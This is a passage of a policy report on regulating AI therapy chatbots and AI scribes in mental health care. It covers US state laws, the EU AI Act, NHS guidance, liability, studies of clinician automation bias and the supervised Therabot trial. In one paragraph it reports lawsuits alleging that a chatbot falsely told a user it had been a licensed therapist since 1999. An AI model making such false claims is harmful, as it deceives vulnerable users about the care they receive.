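In California, whether the clinic can legally use the chatbot depends on how much the chatbot decides. If it takes clients through exercises that the therapist chose, the clinic can argue that the therapist is still the one practising therapy. If it changes the treatment plan without asking the therapist, it is probably performing a function reserved for licensees, which AB 1979 forbids. Because the chatbot remembers clients and responds to them emotionally, it might also count as a companion chatbot and need a crisis protocol under SB 243 and under New York law.

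Under an older California law, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. CalMatters notes that written messages are exempt if a licensed or certified provider has reviewed them, which gives some clinics a reason to review what AI writes. Such review works well for a letter about test results, but not for a live chat.

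Under SB 903, whether the service was legal would have depended on the meaning of "review and approval". If the therapist had 25 clients, and each had three conversations a week with 20 chatbot replies per conversation, the therapist would have 1,500 replies to approve each week. At 20 seconds each, that would take more than eight hours. Approving the exercises in advance and reading the conversations later would take much less time, but a licensing board might not have accepted this as approval.

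In the EU, the clinic could offer the chatbot if it complied with device law. From August 2028, the clinic would also have to put a suitably trained person in charge of oversight, and the maker would have to give that person a way to understand and stop the chatbot. The AI Act fits this service best of these laws because it assumes that software does the work while a person supervises. But it sets no numbers, so a clinic with attentive supervisors and one with a single overworked nurse could both claim to comply.

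The Illinois law blocks a chatbot service supervised by a therapist, but a client can still download a self-help chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy. That chatbot may hold much the same conversations, with no therapist to see a summary or receive an alert.

Some evidence indicates what clients might lose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an evaluation of Wysa, a therapy chatbot, among healthcare workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those who used its AI tools between therapy sessions were three times more likely to complete the sessions. However, people who are determined to finish therapy are more likely to use the tools, so the chatbot may not have caused much of the difference. A clinic could find out more by offering the chatbot to a random half of its clients.

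### Should only people provide therapy?

The best argument for reserving therapy for licensed people is accountability. A licensing board can investigate a therapist who encourages a client's delusions and stop them from practising. A company may face a fine, but no individual there has to answer for each conversation. A licence also guarantees some training. And a therapist in the room can notice that a client who says "I'm fine" hasn't slept or washed for days.

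Supporters can also point to clinicians' distrust of chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a survey in which half of psychiatrists and over 70 per cent of counsellors worried that AI in their field would worsen mental health overall. Clinicians know what can go wrong in therapy, though they also have jobs to protect. Padilla openly presented the bill as protecting patients and also protecting professionals from replacement. These aims partly overlap, because a clinic that dismisses its therapists has nobody to take over when a chatbot raises an alert.

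The lawsuits that supporters cite are weaker evidence for restricting clinics. The committee describes cases against Character.AI, which let users talk to invented characters, and against OpenAI over ChatGPT. In one, a mother alleges that a chatbot falsely told her son it had been a licensed therapist since 1999. He later killed himself. No clinician had supplied or supervised these products. The cases are a good reason to ban false claims and require crisis protocols, but barring therapists from using supervised chatbots would not have prevented any of these deaths or injuries.

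Opponents mainly argue that a ban reduces access to help. Padilla's own office reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. A ban doesn't add therapists, and it may drive people to general-purpose assistants, as Nicholas Jacobson feared strict FDA rules would. But access to a chatbot that doesn't relieve depression is worth little, and using it could delay someone from finding a therapist who would help.

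Broad definitions cause a separate problem. Teladoc and ATA Action, the telehealth lobby, feared SB 903 would restrict AI-powered journals and check-ins between sessions, even when a clinician reads what the client writes. The Medical Board thought the definition of psychotherapy was broad enough to include prescribing medication. It also asked for evidence of how the Illinois law was working and questioned whether enough time had passed to assess it.

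An exception for products that the FDA has authorised would resolve much of the dispute. The version of SB 903 that the committee considered in July included one for direct conversations with patients, provided the product also met federal health privacy rules. The exception would not help anyone yet, because the FDA has authorised no generative AI therapy, but it would give companies a reason to run the trials needed for authorisation. Clinicians could then start using a chatbot once there was good evidence for it. The Illinois law gives companies no such incentive, because even a successful trial would not allow them to sell their product for therapy there.

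### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can override state laws (pre-emption), and the White House wants it to do so for AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department would have to persuade judges that a particular law was invalid.

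The White House then published a policy framework in March 2026. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) reports that the framework urges Congress to pre-empt state AI regulation broadly, but to let states enforce their "generally applicable laws protecting children". The framework does not mention AI in mental health directly. The Illinois law would be hard to fit within the exception for child protection laws, because it regulates AI specifically and covers adults as well as children. California's SB 1119 protects children, but even it might not qualify, because a law about companion chatbots is arguably not generally applicable.

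The framework is a proposal and does not change state law. WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met the president at the end of September 2026 and endorsed industry self-regulation. The firm was still advising businesses in October to prepare for California's new laws, so the states' powers remained in place then.

If Congress overrode AI-specific laws, states might keep some control through ordinary licensing. California's hospital and medical associations say existing licensing law already prohibits AI from delivering psychotherapy. If they are right, and Congress did not override licensing law, a state could still act against a company that offered treatment without a licensed professional. States would probably lose more detailed rules, such as Utah's limits on advertising and data.

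State and federal policy could already conflict in Medicare. Limbic's Unpacked, part of the FDA's TEMPO pilot, uses an AI voice agent to conduct therapy sessions under a clinician's supervision. On its face, the Illinois law would prohibit this. The FDA has agreed not to enforce some of its own requirements, but that doesn't exempt companies from state law. Limbic would need a change in the Illinois law, or a convincing argument that federal law overrides it, before it could safely offer Unpacked there.

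## What do professional bodies ask of clinicians and health services?

State laws such as those in Illinois and Nevada limit which parts of therapy a clinician may hand over to AI. Within those limits, professional bodies expect the clinician to take responsibility for the result. *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, an article from the association of US and Canadian psychology licensing boards (ASPPB), states that AI "cannot assume professional responsibility". In it, the psychologist Ian Nicholson compares AI to a junior staff member whose work someone has to check. The comparison is imperfect, because a junior colleague can explain a mistake and may be disciplined for it.

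Professional bodies broadly agree that clinicians should judge whether a tool is fit for its job, obtain consent, protect records, check outputs, plan for crises and stay competent. But most of their guidance on AI is advisory. A clinician who misuses AI would usually face discipline under older ethics rules that don't mention it.

### Binding rules and advice

The American Psychological Association and the American Psychiatric Association both use the initials APA, so their documents are easy to confuse. The American Psychological Association treats "standards" as mandatory and "guidelines" as recommendations, according to *Standards and Guidelines* (2026), a Too Long Didn't Read page that tracks changes to the association's policy.

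The association's Ethics Code contains binding standards. It can expel members who break them, and many state licensing boards have adopted the code, so a breach can also cost a psychologist their licence. The current code predates modern chatbots, but several of its standards apply to AI:

- Psychologists must get permission from everyone whose voice they record while providing a service.
- They remain responsible for how they interpret a psychological test, even if an automated service scores it.
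- In new fields that have no agreed training, they must still take reasonable steps to work competently and protect clients.

The American Psychological Association is revising the code, and a draft lists AI among the activities it covers. Public comment ended in March 2025. The association's *Ethics Committee Presents* shows that the revision was still a draft at its August 2026 convention.

The American Psychological Association's main text on AI in practice, *Ethical guidance for AI in the professional practice of health service psychology* (2025), is advisory. Talbot (2025), in *APA Ethical Guidance for AI in Professional Practice*, lists its main themes as openness with clients, safeguards against bias, data privacy, validated tools and human oversight. The association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (November 2025) covers general-purpose chatbots and wellness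 apps that people use for their mental health. It attributes their popularity partly to loneliness, a shortage of providers and a health system that discourages providers from accepting insurance.

Psychiatrists in the United States follow the ethical principles of the American Medical Association (AMA), with notes added by the American Psychiatric Association (APA) for their field. The APA's specific advice on AI is mostly cautionary. *APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice* reported that in 2023 the association urged members to be especially careful when using AI to make decisions, entering patient data into AI systems, or recommending AI as treatment.

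In the UK, statutory regulators can stop psychiatrists and clinical psychologists from practising. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) can only expel its members, and an expelled member can carry on seeing clients because UK law doesn't protect the titles "counsellor" and "psychotherapist". The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators, says in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that it held a workshop on AI because of urgent uncertainty about responsibility and oversight.

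The table compares the main duties in the United States with those of NHS staff in England who use AI to write notes. Only the entries marked "binding" come from the psychologists' Ethics Code.

| Duty | US psychologists | US psychiatrists | NHS staff in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the tool | Look for validation, and ask how it handles data | Be cautious while evidence is thin | Use only products the employer has approved |
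| Obtain consent | Get permission to record (binding) | Discuss the tool's purpose and privacy with patients | Tell patients at the start and respect a refusal |
| Protect records | Keep information confidential (binding) | Be careful about entering patient data | Delete recordings that are no longer needed |
| Check outputs | Take responsibility for test interpretations (binding) | Be careful when AI informs a decision | Check every note before filing it |
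| Plan for crises | Ask about chatbot use and watch for dependency | Keep high-risk tools under clinical oversight | List clinical hazards, such as missing information |
| Stay competent | Take reasonable steps in new fields (binding) | Learn how to talk to patients about chatbots | Learn the tool's approved uses |

The advice is least specific about crises. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a guide in a psychiatry journal, gives the most practical advice. It tells health care teams to set up explicit procedures for self-harm, suicidal thoughts, risk of violence and psychosis. A clinic could start by deciding who receives an alert at night and what that person does if the patient doesn't answer the phone.

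Clinicians may also need to plan for chatbots that patients use on their own. In June 2026 the psychologists' association published a guide for patients who use AI. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) recommends that clinicians ask patients about their AI use and watch for distorted thinking that a chatbot has reinforced. The guide advises patients to verify a chatbot's advice and to limit their use so it doesn't displace sleep, work or time with other people.

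### From consent to signed note

These duties apply, for example, when a clinical psychologist in an NHS clinic uses an AI scribe (note-writing software) in a weekly session with a man who has depression.

Clinicians should use only an ambient scribing product that their organisation has approved, according to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. The organisation can choose from a national registry of suppliers, but this gives limited assurance because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

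American psychologists in private practice have to vet AI tools themselves. The American Psychological Association's *Companion Checklist* (2026) includes questions about where and for how long a tool stores data, and whether it comes with a sample consent form. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the association, published a work group's recommendation to also consider the tool's effect on human relationships, whether the psychologist remains accountable, and whether the tool respects the patient's own story and culture. The work group advises doing this before adopting a tool, because it is easier to turn one down than to get rid of it later.

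At the start of the session, the English psychologist tells the man that the software will record them, that she will check the note and that the recording will then be deleted. She doesn't need his explicit consent, because NHS England considers implied consent sufficient for a patient's own care. She may go ahead if he knows about the scribe and doesn't object. If he objects, she has to write the note herself.

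In the United States, the Ethics Code requires a clinician to get permission to record, from both partners if the clients are a couple. LocalScribe, a vendor's blog, reports that the association's guidance calls for explicit consent to record a session but describes having AI expand a clinician's own shorthand as less intrusive. Illinois goes further and requires written consent.

The American rule suits therapy better. Asking for a patient's agreement takes a few seconds, and a depressed patient may find it hard to object to something the therapist has already decided to use. NHS staff should also explain how an objection could affect care, for instance by leaving less time for conversation. This is honest, but it can sound like a penalty for refusing.

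If a patient lacks the capacity to decide, NHS staff check whether anyone has legal authority to decide on the patient's behalf and whether the patient objected earlier. If they find neither, they must decide in the patient's best interests.

NHS England lets staff decide not to use an AI scribe for highly sensitive conversations, but much of therapy fits that description, such as when a patient talks about being abused as a child. In the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *RCPsych and NHS England to develop guidance* (2026), the College and NHS England acknowledged that there was little specific guidance for patients with mental health needs, people with learning disabilities and neurodivergent people. They promised to publish some by September 2026 but do not appear to have done so yet.

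If the man asks her to stop recording at that point, she has to stop. His refusal doesn't apply to what the scribe has already recorded, but he can separately object to the clinic keeping it.

He also says that he thought about ending his life after his divorce but no longer does. The draft might report current suicidal thoughts or leave the remark out, and either mistake could mislead the next clinician. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* gives a similar example, in which a scribe mistakes a patient's hypothetical statement for a confirmed diagnosis. The psychologist has to correct such errors before the note enters the patient's record.

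She has to do this for every note, and soon enough for the review to be meaningful. If she sees six patients a day and leaves the checking until Friday afternoon, she has 30 drafts to compare with her memory of the week. She should also remove details about other people that don't belong in the record, such as his sister's drinking, and add what the microphone missed, for example if he avoided eye contact throughout.

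Some scribes also offer advice. In the American Psychiatric Association's *APA MentalHealthIT PMHScribe Inquiry*, a vendor answering the association's questions says its billing-code tool includes "psychiatric decisional AI" on matters such as suicidality and lithium. A buyer should ask whether this AI advises the clinician on treatment or only helps select a billing code. A psychologist interviewed by the Australian Psychological Society warns that a scribe's suggested "next steps" can narrow a clinician's thinking and give generic ideas false authority. The work group's advice to reason independently before consulting AI is a sensible precaution.

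Giving advice can also make a scribe a medical device in Britain. In July 2026 the MHRA confirmed that software is not a medical device if it is intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Software is a device if it is meant to support diagnosis or treatment, or if it acts without a clinician's review, for instance by placing orders, according to Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*. A year earlier, NHS England wanted any product that summarises consultations to be registered as at least a class I device, as the local medical committees' group SSLMCs reported. Since ordinary scribes now fall outside device law, patients depend more on the clinician's check and the clinic's own safety work.

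After correcting the note, the psychologist signs it off. NHS England suggests adding a line to say that a scribe helped write it and a professional has reviewed it. The clinic can then delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's accuracy or the patient has asked for a copy.

Deleting the recording prevents a leak of everything the man said, but it removes the best evidence if he later disputes the note. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a small random sample of recordings for a month, with the patients' knowledge, and have someone compare them with the signed notes.

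American therapists also need to consider where an AI scribe files its notes. Federal privacy law gives extra protection to a therapist's notes on what a client said, but only if the therapist keeps them separate from the rest of the record. A detailed account of the session that the scribe files in the main record would not have that protection.

### What the clinic has to do

Clinics have their own duties because a therapist can't test a supplier's software or decide how much time she gets to check its output. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS organisations remain responsible for deploying AI scribes safely even when the product is not a medical device.

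England has two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for suppliers and DCB0160 for the organisations that adopt their products. The supplier must set out its evidence of safety in a report, and both the supplier and the clinic must appoint a clinical safety officer. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) advises clinics to always ask for the supplier's report, which may list safeguards that the supplier expects the clinic to provide.

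The psychologist's review is likely to be one of those safeguards, and it takes time. If a clinic has 20 psychologists who each write 30 notes a week and spend four minutes checking each note, the checks take 40 hours a week in total. A clinic that allots all the time saved on typing to extra appointments leaves no time for these checks, which are its main safeguard.

NHS England also wants clinics to collect monitoring data separately from the manufacturer. Clinics should check whether the scribe works for people with different accents or speech disorders, and whether some patients stay away because they don't want software listening. A pilot can last up to four months, but it doesn't exempt the supplier from the rules.

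NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the two standards, which date from 2018. They must take the standards seriously but can depart from them for a good reason, although Shahidipour, who works at NHS England, calls the standards mandatory. The law behind such standards changed to "must comply" in July 2025, and since February 2026 it can also cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these stronger powers when it revises the standards.

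Eleven focus groups held in 2025 found that the standards lack rules on AI governance and are not enforced strongly enough. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical risk management* (2018), a page that still lists DCB0129 as active.

The standards may also not cover therapy chatbots. Shahidipour explains that they don't apply to a software-only medical device that isn't part of a health IT system, even if the NHS uses it. A depression app that patients download on a clinic's recommendation could be such a device. According to NHS England's scribe guidance, however, safety requirements apply to all digital products in the NHS. A clinic would be wise to carry out a DCB0160 assessment even if the standards don't apply, because the risks to patients are the same whether or not the app connects to their records.

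In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act gives similar duties to deployers of high-risk AI. A clinic has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and appoint competent people to oversee it. If the clinic has reason to think the system is dangerous, it has to stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties don't apply yet, and they probably won't cover an ordinary scribe, which is unlikely to count as high-risk.

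### Who answers when a supervised tool fails?

Suppose the man tells the psychologist that he has been saving up tablets. The scribe leaves this out of the note, and the psychologist signs it without reading it and then goes on leave. A colleague relies on the note and doesn't ask about suicide, and the man takes an overdose.

In England, the psychologist's regulator could investigate her. In a negligence claim, the court would apply the Bolam test and consider whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted as she did. Their opinion would also have to withstand logical analysis. She would struggle to pass this test because NHS England tells staff to check every note.

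The man would probably sue the NHS organisation. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, considers this far more likely than a claim against the developer. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence. An NHS trust also has a non-delegable duty of care, so it stays responsible for a patient's treatment even if it relies on someone else's product. According to *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an article by the law firm Clyde & Co about an expert panel's statement, a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective.

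NHS Resolution would normally cover the claim, even if the psychologist had used an unapproved app, as long as she was treating NHS patients as part of her job. A therapist in private practice would depend on her own insurance. Clyde & Co warns that some policies don't make clear whether they cover harm involving AI.

The man would also have to prove that the negligence caused his injury, usually by showing that he would probably have avoided the overdose if the note had been accurate. If the colleague would have asked about the tablets but had only a 40 per cent chance of preventing the overdose, the claim would normally fail. The panel sees no reason in principle why courts couldn't apply a more generous test to AI, under which a claim can succeed if the negligence materially contributed to the harm.

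The trust could try to recover its costs from the scribe's supplier, which is much easier if the contract provides for it. It would also need to know which version of the software was running, so NHS Resolution advises organisations to record versions and document why clinicians followed or overrode a recommendation.

Liability is less clear if every clinician was careful. Suppose a clinic properly tests a chatbot and uses it as instructed, but the chatbot fails to send an alert. The clinic could argue that nobody there was negligent. The patient might then have to claim against the developer, but the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective products and may not cover software on its own. Clyde & Co suggests that a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product while a chatbot might not. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing these rules.

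A new EU Product Liability Directive should soon put patients in a stronger position. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and recognises medically established psychological harm. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Should developers carry more of the burden?

Medical groups object to making clinicians responsible for nearly everything. At the FDA's November 2025 meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that physicians face the greatest safety and liability risk when regulators provide no further oversight or guidance. She wanted regulators to "shift the responsibility back to developers" before tools reach the market (Craven, 2025, *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices*).

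Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association wanted a public list of the products that the FDA has cleared and those it has chosen not to regulate. Her association asked for standard labels that give a model identifier, validation studies, limitations and warnings. Both proposals would help clinicians meet their existing duties, because a psychologist can hardly judge whether a tool is fit for use without knowing which model it runs on or whether anyone has tested it.

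The AMA's policy goes further and would hold developers of autonomous clinical AI liable for harm that comes directly from a system's failure. If an employer requires doctors to use a tool whose risks they can't reduce, the policy would hold the employer liable.

The strength of this argument depends on the tool. The psychologist heard what the man said about the tablets, so she was the best person to catch the scribe's omission, and it is fair to hold her responsible for signing the note unread. But with a chatbot, the developer controls how it responds when she isn't there. Like the prescriber of the FDA committee's depression chatbot, she should answer only for her own choices, such as how she responds to its alerts.

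### The National Commission's proposals

The MHRA set up the independent National AI Commission in September 2025 to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. According to its minutes, members agreed early on that unclear liability was a significant barrier to adoption. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission received 761 responses to a call for evidence, and that 73 per cent of respondents thought the current framework was insufficient to ensure safety and performance.

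The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. It proposes a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, health services, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the main changes:

- Contracts between manufacturers and health services would set out which risk controls each side must provide.
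- Health services would get a toolkit to assess whether they are ready to use AI safely.
- The government would work with health organisations to make sure that patients who receive poor care have access to redress.
- The MHRA would gain stronger powers, including fines for manufacturers that break the law.

The commission also wants some products to reach patients in stages, starting with health services that can supervise them well. This resembles the FDA's TEMPO pilot. The commission notes that many makers of AI products place them in class I themselves, and it thinks some of these products need more scrutiny before use. Such scrutiny could close the gap that lets a company certify its own depression chatbot in Great Britain.

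The commission recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for faults they couldn't control. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, has argued for a fairer division of liability. Its deputy medical director, Sarah Townley, welcomed the commission's view but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation on product liability law, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. Her criticism is fair, because contracts between a trust and its supplier can settle which of them pays but don't normally give an injured patient a claim against the developer.

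The BACP welcomed the report, especially its emphasis on human relationships, openness and accountability. It wants clients to know when a practitioner is using AI and to have a meaningful choice about it. It also wants good training for members who use AI, and accepts that some won't want to use it. The BACP noted that much of the report concerns physical health and called the recommendations a starting point for mental health.

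The proposed contracts would help a counsellor in private practice less than they would help the NHS. A large trust can negotiate over risk controls and compensation, but a counsellor who pays monthly for an AI scribe usually has to accept the company's standard terms. Legal minimum requirements for suppliers would help these practitioners more than advice on negotiating contracts. The government has said it will respond to the recommendations separately.

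## Does human oversight catch the errors it is meant to catch?

Clinics rely on a psychologist to correct an AI scribe's notes, or on a nurse to read a chatbot's alerts. Rules that depend on such reviewers, including Article 14 of the EU AI Act, work only if the reviewer notices a wrong output, has time to act and is willing to overrule the machine. Most studies of whether reviewers meet these conditions involve doctors in other fields, but a few are in mental health. Reviewers catch many errors, but they often accept a wrong answer that looks well supported.

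### Do clinicians notice wrong advice?

The main mental health experiment, reported in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), predates ChatGPT. The researchers asked 220 US clinicians, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation supposedly from a machine-learning model. The researchers had actually written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Five experts had scored every drug for every patient, from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best.

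The clinicians averaged 0.36 without advice, 0.38 with correct advice and 0.30 with wrong advice. Only the drop after wrong advice was statistically significant. The recommendations alone would have scored 0.67, so the clinicians ignored most of the correct advice and still let some of the wrong advice mislead them.

Advice made no difference to the clinicians' average, partly because so much of it was wrong. On these figures, the gains and losses cancel out when about 32% of recommendations are wrong. With 5% wrong, the clinicians would have averaged about 0.38, a small gain but still far below 0.67.

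Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, and statistical adjustment widened the gap to 14 points. If the advice on the other three cases did no harm, the gap on the cases with planted errors was about 28 points.

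NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in a trial used AI advice, although doing so was optional. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed AI advice is worse than none.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms. The first ten AI suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

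These experiments include more AI errors than a good product should make, so they probably exaggerate the harm in everyday use. Other studies counted how often AI advice corrected a doctor and how often it misled one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and sources, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with pathologists, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples.

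| Task | Decisions with AI | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions | 736 | 110 (15%) | 23 (3%) |
| Lung pathology | 5,264 | 477 (9%) | 32 (0.6%) |
| Share of tumour cells | 560 | 29 (5%) | 38 (7%) |

The lung tool corrected about 15 answers for each one it made wrong, while the tumour-cell tool did slightly more harm than good. Doctors had the final say in all three studies. To judge a tool, a clinic therefore needs to know how often the tool is wrong and how often its own staff notice, as well as whether a professional reviews the output.

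Today's best models are stronger than those in the ChatGPT and dermatology studies and should make fewer mistakes. But a reviewer who has seen 500 good drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully.

### Do explanations and training help?

One common remedy is to have the software explain its advice. In the United States, decision support software can fall outside device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its advice. The experiments give little reason to think that explanations alone are enough for clinicians to catch errors.

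In some of the cases that came with a recommendation, Jacobs and colleagues also showed the clinicians four parts of the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians given this explanation averaged a score of 0.26, the lowest result in the study. They averaged 0.33 when the explanation was based on prescribing rules, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Rules may be safer because a clinician can check them against the patient, but the difference between the two scores could be due to chance.

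*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from another experiment, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not solve the problem. It also cites a study in which explanations that contained errors still made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

The sources an AI cites can also mislead the people checking its answers. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors who thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a triage tool that quotes a patient saying "I'd never do anything" next to a low-risk score could falsely reassure a nurse in the same way.

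The sources also helped doctors accept good advice, so removing them would have a downside. When doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time if they saw support for it and 34% of the time if they didn't.

Health professionals told the UK's National Commission that a lack of AI training increases the risk of automation bias, according to Patient Safety Learning. But the doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically, and this didn't eliminate the bias. Training may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

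Knowing about AI may also make clinicians distrust it too much. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, while those who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose it 5% of the time. Clinicians who were more familiar with it were also more confident and less accurate.

### Do reviewers have the time and the will to object?

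The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that clinicians' workloads leave little room for careful oversight, especially in poorly funded services, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). This is plausible, but the one experiment here that varied time pressure, *Stuck on Suggestions*, had mixed results. Experts gave up a correct judgement about 7% of the time whether or not they had to hurry, but their mistakes were larger when they did. More time might therefore make errors less serious without making them rarer.

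The effort needed to correct an error may matter as much as time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A psychologist will probably approve more wrong notes from an AI scribe if she can accept a note with one click but has to retype a paragraph to fix it.

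The closest study of routine oversight in mental health comes from Headway, a US company with a network of 80,000 providers. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten therapists who audit notes from first appointments. The auditors check 13 criteria, such as whether the provider recorded any history of self-harm. In August 2025, Headway began showing them a language model's pass or fail recommendation for each criterion, with reasons. The study compared 9,711 notes from before the change with 2,677 from after it.

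The average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but the changes for individual auditors ranged from a 35% fall to a 35% rise. The large shifts occurred on criteria where auditors agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time. Auditors passed more notes on the criteria for self-harm, trauma and harm to others, and fewer on whether the treatment plan followed the evidence.

The AI may have found mentions of self-harm that auditors used to overlook in long notes, or the auditors may have stopped looking for themselves. It is unclear which happened, because nobody independently re-marked the notes. Reviews became only 8% faster, at about eight minutes each, which suggests that the auditors were still reading the notes. Headway employees took part in the study, and the company has an interest in the tool's success.

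### The Therabot trial

The Therabot trial tested a generative AI therapy chatbot while staff supervised it, so it provides evidence about both the treatment and the supervision. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes the trial, which Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published in 2025. They recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one.

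*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, describes a study that randomly assigned 106 people to get access to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. On average, users sent 260 messages and spent more than six hours on the app. Only seven of the 210 participants withdrew.

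After four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27, had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. For anxiety and weight concerns, the researchers reported effect sizes, which measure the gap between groups in standard deviations, with 0.8 considered large by convention. The effect size for anxiety was 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. For weight concerns, it was 0.82 and then 0.63.

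In the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, trained staff checked every reply, but only after the chatbot had sent it. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) explains that the software also checked for signs of suicidal thoughts and offered a button to reach emergency help. According to CrisisTalk, users in danger could keep talking to the chatbot. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct a reply.

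Staff intervened 28 times across roughly 27,600 user messages, or about once per thousand. If reading a message and its reply takes 20 seconds, they spent about 153 hours reading, or five and a half hours per intervention. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 users would need about 480 full-time reviewers over the eight weeks. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Jacobson personally monitored all the messages. A commercial service could not rely on its founder to do this for long. Limbic's clinicians, by contrast, mostly review sessions afterwards.

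The count of 28 also includes only problems that staff noticed. To estimate how many they missed, a second team would have to read a sample of conversations without knowing where the first team had intervened.

The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so part of the improvement in users' symptoms may have come from getting daily prompts, using a new app and expecting to feel better. The trial also can't show whether Therabot works better than a self-help workbook or an older scripted chatbot.

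The groups differed by 3.5 points after four weeks. A fall of 5 points is usually considered meaningful for an individual patient. An average benefit of this size could still be valuable, but it might well be smaller in a trial with a more active comparison.

The monitoring may also have improved the results, because contact from a worried researcher can itself help a participant. A later trial could compare full monitoring with monitoring of alerts only, if earlier results indicate that the lighter version is safe enough to test.

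The participants were also an unusual group. About 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, and people who answer an advertisement for an AI chatbot probably already like the idea of using one. Treatment outside the study is less of a concern, because almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving none.

Jacobson told MedPath that the results do not validate the therapy apps already on sale, most of which probably have no trained researchers watching conversations. Heinz said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health care".

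### What happens after an alert?

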